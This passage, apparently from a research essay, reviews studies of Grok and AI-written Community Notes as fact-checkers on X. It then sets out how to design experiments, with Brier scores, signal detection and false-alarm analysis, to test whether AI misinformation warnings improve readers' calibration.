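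Grok may also be drawing people away from Community Notes. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, describes a working paper by Zhou and Hou that compared Community Notes activity in the three months after Grok's launch with a projection based on the three months before. The numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes were all significantly below the projection. Renault and colleagues also found fewer new notes, but do not claim that Grok was the cause.

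If people ask Grok instead of writing notes, only a few dozen people see the answer, whereas everyone would have seen a note's warning. Grok's accuracy could also suffer, because volunteers who write notes supply some of the evidence it uses. In the airport case, Grok began citing the Community Note within about a minute of the note's first known appearance, and its answers improved. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* likewise concludes that curated evidence is the most promising way to improve automated fact-checking.

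### When a system can only say "misleading"

X displays only Community Notes that label a post misleading, but Grok can also label a post true. To study what this rule leaves out, Wack and Warren used a sample of requests to Grok from January and February 2026. After they excluded replies and deleted posts, 29,294 questioned posts remained. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of them and labeled 51.4% of those true.

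Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes confirming questioned posts. X displayed none of them, even though raters marked these notes "helpful" 60.6% of the time, compared with 50.0% for notes that called a post misleading.

Professional fact-checkers also rarely rate claims as true. Across 39 organizations, only 8% of verdicts were "true". The exception is Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions with a yes or a no. About 74% of its verdicts were "true", so the low share elsewhere probably comes from how fact-checkers choose claims.

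Warning notes like X's give almost no help to a reader who wrongly doubts an accurate post. X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true. If Grok's verdicts are correct, the absence of a note should raise the chance that a questioned post is true from 51.4% to only 52.8%, so readers who take unlabelled posts as true would often be wrong. An explicit verdict of "true" is much more informative. When Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model check a sample of the posts that Grok had called true, its verdicts matched Grok's on 84% of the posts it could decide.

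Perplexity's verdicts matched 80% of Grok's "false" verdicts, but two AI systems that search the same web can make the same mistakes, so the agreement doesn't prove that half of the questioned posts were true. An AI model classified 24% of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no question. Excluding these requests raised the "true" share only slightly, to 53.2%.

When about half of the posts that users ask a bot to check are false, the bot's "false" verdicts are much more reliable than they would be across a mostly accurate feed.

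Users also seem to know roughly how often Grok confirms a claim. When Wack and Warren asked 1,000 American adults to guess, the median answer was 45% to 54%. But to judge a particular verdict, a reader would need to know how often Grok rates false posts as true. Readers have little to check its verdicts against, since only 30% of its answers named a source or gave a link.

### AI notes that people have to approve

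X also lets AI systems write Community Notes, which human volunteers then rate as usual. According to Indicator, AI wrote about 18% of the notes rated helpful in early January 2026, up from 11% in December. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran such a system for three months. It wrote 1,614 notes, and X marked each one as written by AI. The table gives average ratings by volunteers with different politics, calculated from the paper's statistical model. A rating of 1 means "helpful" and 0 means "not helpful".

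| Raters | Notes by people | Notes by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Neutral | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Right-leaning | 0.73 | 0.74 |

People across the political spectrum found the AI notes at least as helpful as human ones, even though they knew AI had written them. Raters considered the AI notes more neutral in language and better sourced. However, right-leaning raters saw almost no difference between the two, and the AI notes' advantage was also smaller among people with stronger views on either side.

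X displayed 13% of the AI-written notes, compared with 18% of the human-written notes. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones. Li and Bakker were testing a system they had built, and the volunteers who rate notes may be more open to corrections than most users.

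A note also has to be rated helpful by people who usually disagree with each other, while Grok's replies appear without that check. The rating process may make AI verdicts more acceptable to people who distrust the AI or its owner, but the ratings don't show whether a note changed anyone's belief.

### What requests can't show about belief

A person who asks Grok whether a post is true may want to know, may already be sure and want support in an argument, or may be mocking whoever wrote the post, and the request looks the same in each case. Neither Bobek and colleagues nor Wack and Warren could observe whether users accepted the answers. Repeated use is also weak evidence of trust, because people who used Grok more than once were more likely than one-time users to use it for debates (19% versus 10%) and less likely to use it for verification.

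Other people's reactions are just as hard to interpret. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that users made through Grok with 50 they wrote themselves. Within a day, 72% of the people who wrote their own corrections had received a personal attack, compared with none of those who used Grok.

That could mean people accept a correction more calmly when it comes from a bot, but Caramancion counted only attacks on the user, so insults aimed at Grok would not have been included. The sample also included users who had only asked Grok whether a claim was true, which is less provocative than calling it false. Each correction needed at least one reply to qualify, and Grok's own answer may have counted, so some of these users may have received no human replies.

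The survey experiment by Renault and colleagues measured belief, but its participants had not asked for the fact-checks they saw. People who ask out of curiosity may be more willing to change their minds than those participants were, and people who want support for an argument may ignore an answer they don't like.

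## How to test whether an AI warning improves calibration

Most of the experiments described so far asked people to rate claims on short scales, such as 1 to 4. Those ratings can't show whether readers ended up about as confident as they should be. A company that plans to put AI warnings on posts could test this before release by running a two-wave experiment that asks participants for probabilities.

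### Choosing the claims

The posts should be a random sample from the platform where the system will run, not claims fact-checkers have already picked. Several people should judge whether each post is true, without seeing the AI's verdict.

If a test uses a realistic base rate, such as one false post in twenty, someone who rates 40 posts sees only two false ones. Showing equal numbers of true and false posts would make the analysis easier, but the AI's warnings would be right far more often than in real use. The designer can instead recruit more people and draw each person's two false posts from a pool of a hundred or more. A separate group could see the usual half-and-half mix, to show how well results from standard experiments carry over to realistic base rates.

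The sample should include posts that nobody can confirm or refute yet, because AI fact-checkers do worst on breaking news. Participants rate these posts immediately, and the researchers score the ratings once the facts are clear. Some posts will never be resolved, and for those the researchers can tell only whether a warning raised or lowered people's ratings.

The test has to include the AI's mistakes. The designer runs the system once on each post, soon after the post appears, and shows participants whatever the system produced. If the system flags 5% of true posts, a participant who sees 38 true posts gets about two wrong warnings, so 3,000 participants would provide more than 5,000 reactions to mistakes.

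### Who sees which warning

One group sees the posts without warnings. Other groups see the AI's warnings in identical wording but attributed to different sources, such as the platform's AI or an independent fact-checker, or to no source at all. Another group sees the same posts with a notice that only asks people to read carefully. Comparing this group with the groups that saw warnings shows how much the AI's verdict itself adds.

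A test should randomly assign which people see warnings in their feeds, as well as which posts carry them. Unlabelled posts in a feed with warnings are a poor baseline, because readers may take the lack of a warning as a sign that a post is true (the implied truth effect). Researchers can measure this spillover by comparing belief in the same unlabelled posts between feeds with warnings and feeds without any.

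For each true post that the AI wrongly flags as false, researchers should also compare how much participants doubt it in the groups with and without warnings. Such posts probably look odd to people too, so participants might doubt them even without a warning.

### Asking about distrust beforehand

People who give the same answer to a question about trust may hold different opinions. *UnexpectedParrots* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey that asked how much people trusted scientists and other experts to give accurate information. A scientist would be rating their own group, and someone who thinks science has become politicised would be answering a question about politics, but both could pick the same point on the scale. Hazra and colleagues built a tool that has simulated participants take a draft survey and searches their reasoning for such differences. It can show that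 a question is ambiguous, but not how many real people read it each way.

About a week before the first wave, the designer should ask participants separately how much they think the company cares whether a post is true (the accuracy motive) and whether they think it gains from harming or protecting one side (perceived bias). It helps to ask about the software and its owner separately, since people may suspect only the owner of having motives.

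To measure the likelihood ratio directly, researchers can also ask people how many of 100 true posts they think the system would flag, and how many of 100 false ones. Someone who answers 20 and 60 has a ratio of one third, so a warning should lower their belief that a post is true from 50% to 25%. If it drops only to 40%, distrust alone can't explain the weak response, and the person may not have noticed the warning or thought it through.

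### Scoring probabilities

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score for weather forecasts in 1950 that suits this experiment. It is the squared distance between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Giving a false claim a 40% chance of being true scores 0.16, and giving it 20% scores 0.04.

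The score also rewards honest answers. Someone who privately believes a claim with probability *q* but answers *p* can expect a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q. Researchers can therefore pay people more for lower scores, so that people expect to earn less if they misstate their beliefs to support a party or to say what the researchers seem to want.

To separate calibration from the rest of the score, researchers group the answers by stated probability. In the formula, *n* is the number of answers in group *k*, *N* is the number of answers overall, *o* with the subscript *k* is the share of claims in the group that are true, and *o* with a bar is the share of all claims that are true:

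$$\bar{B} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (p_k - o_k)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (o_k - \bar{o})^2 + \bar{o}(1 - \bar{o})$$

The sum containing p is the calibration error. The subtracted sum is the resolution, which measures how well the answers separate mostly true claims from mostly false ones. The remaining term depends only on the mix of true and false claims, so a warning can't change it.

The well-calibrated reader from the first section, who gave plausible claims an 80% chance of being true and doubtful ones 20%, has a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.16. A general warning that lowers every estimate by ten percentage points raises this reader's calibration error to 0.01 and Brier score to 0.17. For the more credulous reader, who started at 90% and 30%, the same warning lowers the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16.

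Calibration alone is a poor goal. Suppose half of all claims are false and a reader gives every claim a 50% chance of being true. The reader is perfectly calibrated but can't tell true claims from false ones. An AI then flags 90% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones, and the reader lowers the flagged claims to 20% and leaves the others at 50%. The Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.17, but the calibration error rises from zero to 0.10, mainly because about 90% of the unflagged claims are true and the reader still gives them only 50%. Researchers should therefore use the Brier score to judge whether a warning helped, and can use the calibration error to find what readers still get wrong.

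Measuring calibration also takes many claims. If people give an 80% chance to only 20 different claims, luck in how many are true adds about 0.008 on average to the measured error for those claims, nearly as much as the general warning added. Using several hundred posts reduces this problem, as does having every group rate the same posts.

### Better judgment or more doubt

Discernment can appear to grow when people only change how they use a rating scale. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, modelled people who rate headlines from 1 to 7 with a fixed ability to tell true from false. The gap between average ratings of true and false headlines was 1.0 points when the ratings were spread across the scale and 2.2 points when they were mostly 1s and 7s. They recommend a measure from signal detection theory that is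 roughly the chance that a random true headline gets a higher rating than a random false one. In their model, differences in how people used the scale changed this measure by less than 0.02.

For yes-or-no judgments, signal detection theory uses the share of true claims that people accept (*H*) and the share of false claims that they accept (*F*). The function *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve:

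$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Sensitivity (d′) is the ability to tell true claims from false ones. Response bias (c) is higher when people need more convincing before they accept any claim. In this invented example, a general warning changes only response bias.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 95% | 80% |
| False claims accepted | 71% | 40% |
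| Gap | 24 points | 40 points |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Response bias (c) | −1.1 | −0.3 |

A researcher who looked only at the gap would report a large improvement in judgment, although people had only become harder to convince.

Probabilities are less open to this objection than ratings. Choosing 7 instead of 6 on a rating scale may be only a habit, but someone who says 95% instead of 70% is making a stronger prediction, which improves their Brier score if they are right and worsens it if they are wrong.

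*A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, by Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, adds a third measure, myside bias, which is how much more convincing people need to accept claims that go against their views than claims that fit them. A warning could leave sensitivity unchanged and still help by making people as strict with their own side as with the other. To detect this, the designer needs both true and false posts that favour each side.

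### When noise looks like backfire

People often give different answers when asked the same question twice. Suppose participants rate a false claim 40% likely to be true on average, and their answers three weeks apart have a correlation of 0.5. Because of regression to the mean, those who first said 10% will say 25% on average the second time, even if they have learned nothing new. If a correction lowers everyone's belief by 10 points, this group will average 15%, which is still higher than their first answer. A researcher without a control group would conclude that the correction had backfired among the people who doubted the claim most. With a correlation of 0.9, the same group would average 3% after the correction, so it would not appear to have backfired.

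Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, tested whether this happens in practice. Participants in two experiments (388 and 532 people) rated 21 false claims from 0 to 10, then rated them again three weeks later. Only one of the two groups in each experiment read a correction after the first rating.

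In the first experiment, 13% of the ratings in the correction group rose by two points or more, compared with 24% in the group that saw no corrections, so these increases are not evidence that the corrections backfired. The second experiment gave a similar result, although the paper's text appears to swap the two groups' percentages. No claim had more such increases with a correction than without one.

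The increases were most common for claims that people answered least consistently. How consistently the control group answered explained 37% of the differences between claims in the first experiment and 53% in the second. Claims people considered important were no more likely to show increases, contrary to the theory that people defend cherished beliefs. One claim that came close to a group-level backfire was that Marmite, a yeast spread, is mostly made of meat, which few Americans are likely to feel strongly about.

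Swire-Thompson and colleagues also cite their earlier review of 31 studies, in which 81% of the reported backfire effects came from measures with a single question. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* tried to replicate one such effect with better methods but did not find it. It used several questions for each outcome, measured beliefs before, immediately after and a week after the correction, and included a group that saw no correction.

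A test of AI warnings needs the same safeguards, including when it measures trust. People who report very little trust in a company one week will on average report slightly more the next. A designer who followed only the most distrustful participants might conclude that the warnings raised their trust, even though an equally distrustful group without warnings would show the same rise.

### A second wave after a mistake

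Participants in the first wave mostly won't learn which warnings were wrong, so in the second wave the researcher tells a random third of them that a warning they saw was a mistake, tells another third that a warning proved right, and tells the rest nothing. Everyone then rates new posts, some with warnings. The group told about a correct warning shows whether being right earns trust. Wang and Huang's experiment on false denials had no such group.

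A fall in trust after a mistake can be an improvement. To check, the experimenter can ask participants again how many of 100 flagged posts are false. If the true figure is 49 and their answer drops from 90 to 60, they have a more accurate view of the system after learning of the mistake. The fall in trust is harmful if they start to ignore warnings that deserve attention. When the experiment ends, participants should receive a list of the warnings that were wrong.

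### How often a warning has to be right

An illustrative example shows what such a test might find. Suppose a correct warning lowers belief in a false claim from 0.4 to 0.2. The Brier score falls from 0.16 to 0.04, a gain of 0.12. A wrong warning lowers belief in a true claim from 0.7 to 0.5, and the score rises from 0.09 to 0.25, a loss of 0.16. The warnings break even when the share that are right, *r*, satisfies

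$$0.12\,r = 0.16\,(1 - r)$$

which gives an r of about 57%.

Whether a system reaches 57% depends heavily on the base rate of false posts. The table shows results for the earlier system, which flags 90% of false posts and 5% of true ones. The last column gives the net change in Brier score over 10,000 posts.

| Share of posts that are false | Correct warnings | Wrong warnings | Warnings that are right | Net gain |
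|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% | +500 |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% | +152 |
| 7% | 630 | 465 | 58% | +1 |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% | −22 |

A company that tested this system on equal numbers of true and false posts would find it very successful, but it would make readers' beliefs slightly less accurate on a platform where one post in twenty is false.

The break-even point also depends on the reader. A credulous reader might give false claims a 0.7 probability of being true and true claims 0.9. If a warning lowers each probability by 0.2, this reader breaks even when 25% of warnings are right. A sceptical reader who starts at 0.2 and 0.5 and drops by the same amount breaks even at 86%. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* found that people lean slightly towards doubt, so many readers may need fairly accurate warnings.

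Distrust can protect people from a poor warning system. If a distrustful reader starts at 0.4 and 0.7 but drops by only 0.05 after a warning, the break-even point is 46%. With one post in twenty false, this reader would benefit very slightly from the same warnings that make a more trusting reader's beliefs worse. The weak reaction would be an advantage here, though a designer might mistake it for a failure.

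Spillover from warnings onto unlabelled posts could matter more than any of this. On that platform, 9,025 true posts and 50 false ones carry no warning. If warnings elsewhere make readers one percentage point more doubtful of these posts, the net loss grows from 22 to 77. If they make readers one point more trusting, the loss becomes a gain of 31. A study would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change, assuming that participants' average beliefs have a standard deviation of 10 points.

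These calculations count believing a falsehood and doubting a truth as equally bad. If a designer gives errors about false claims twice the weight, the break-even point falls from 57% to 40%. Guay and colleagues recommend preregistering such weights.

### What storm warnings show about false alarms

Weather researchers have long studied whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings (the cry wolf effect). In a laboratory experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had people decide whether to salt a town's roads against ice, using a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid. They varied how often the advice was a false alarm and found a moderate cry wolf effect among 354 participants, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*.

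Evidence from real storms is mixed. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared American tornado casualties across places with different false alarm ratios, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado. They found that more people died or were injured where the recent local ratio was higher, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports.

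Trainor et al. (2015) surveyed people after tornadoes and found that those in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to protect themselves. They estimated that a ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action, but they urged caution about this result. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such link in the south-eastern United States.

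People's impressions of how often false alarms occur are a poor explanation for the link between false alarm ratios and behaviour. Most areas have a ratio above 50%, but 65% of the people whom Trainor et al. surveyed rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10. After adjusting for other factors, Trainor et al. found that people's impressions depended on how much they trusted local forecasters and not on the county's actual ratio. Counties with many false alarms may therefore differ in some other way that affects behaviour, so an AI designer has good reason to vary the number of wrong warnings at random, as LeClerc and Joslyn did.

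Readers of AI warnings also get much less feedback than people who hear a siren. In the town of Carnation, where a warning siren went off by mistake several times, a resident told Nautilus that the next time it sounded she would wait to find out whether the danger was real. Everyone there could see that no disaster had followed. Someone who scrolls past a true post marked false may never learn of the mistake, so false alarms could mislead readers for years without lowering their trust.

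### Comparing remedies

The illustrative system can show what three possible changes might be worth on a platform where one post in twenty is false. As before, the figures add up gains and losses over 10,000 posts and ignore spillover.

| Change | Net gain |
|---|---|
| None | −22 |
| Raise the threshold, so that the system flags 73% of false posts and 1% of true ones | +28 |
| Correct wrong warnings, so that belief in the true posts recovers from 0.5 to 0.6 | +21 |
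| Mark half of the true posts as true, and 5% of the false ones by mistake | +295 |

With a higher threshold, the system warns only when it is more certain. Here, that makes 79% of the warnings right instead of 49%, but the system misses 137 false posts instead of 50. An even higher threshold that flagged only 0.1% of true posts would catch 43% of the false ones, and the net gain would drop to 25. The road-salting experiment suggests that fewer false alarms also make people more willing to act on the next warning. But the tornado surveys suggest that people may not notice the improvement, and people who only half trust a labeller may discount warnings that seldom appear.

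Marking true posts produces a large gain in the example because 95% of posts in the feed are true, but the reader gives those posts only a 70% chance of being true. The calculation assumes that a "true" mark raises belief by 0.15. The "TRUE" stamps that Pennycook and colleagues tested helped slightly overall, but they made people warier of unstamped headlines, so a system that can verify only a few posts may do more harm than good.

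Stating an error rate tells readers how often the system has been wrong. He et al. point out that people often know little about a chatbot's training, expertise or biases. LeClerc and Joslyn's results, as InsuranceNewsNet describes them, support giving the probability of bad weather along with the warning. Similarly, an AI warning could say that about half of the posts that carry it turn out to be false. That figure must be based on the platform's own mix of posts. The 95% from a test with equal numbers of true and false posts is accurate for that test but would badly mislead users. The weather evidence may not fully apply to AI warnings, because people who get a frost forecast find out by morning whether it was right.

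There is more direct evidence for giving reasons. He and colleagues cite studies in which fact-checks worked better when they came with more detail or an explanation of how the platform produced its warnings. But they also cite preliminary research in which AI chatbots were as good at strengthening conspiracy beliefs as at weakening them, so a fluent explanation may also make an incorrect warning more convincing. The designer should therefore randomize whether a warning comes with reasons, and analyse correct and incorrect warnings separately. Reasons help readers judge warnings if they increase the effect of correct warnings more than the effect of incorrect ones.

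Correcting wrong warnings reduces the harm they do. In the example, a reader whose belief in a true post recovers to 0.6 after a correction loses 0.07 instead of 0.16, and the break-even point falls from 57% to 37%. Issuing a correction may reduce trust only slightly, as it did when CBC retracted its false story. *False alarms and near misses* (UCL Warning Research Centre, 2023) advises that openness by agencies can reduce scepticism towards warnings and those who issue them.

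How a correction explains the mistake may also matter. When Trainor et al. asked people what a false alarm is, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen, while 35% described a warning without good cause, and some of this second group mentioned lies. A company could say what evidence the AI had and why it was misleading, so that fewer readers suspect a motive. Researchers can test this in the second wave by giving a bare correction to some of the people who saw a wrong warning and an explained correction to others, then comparing how the two groups respond to the next correct warning.
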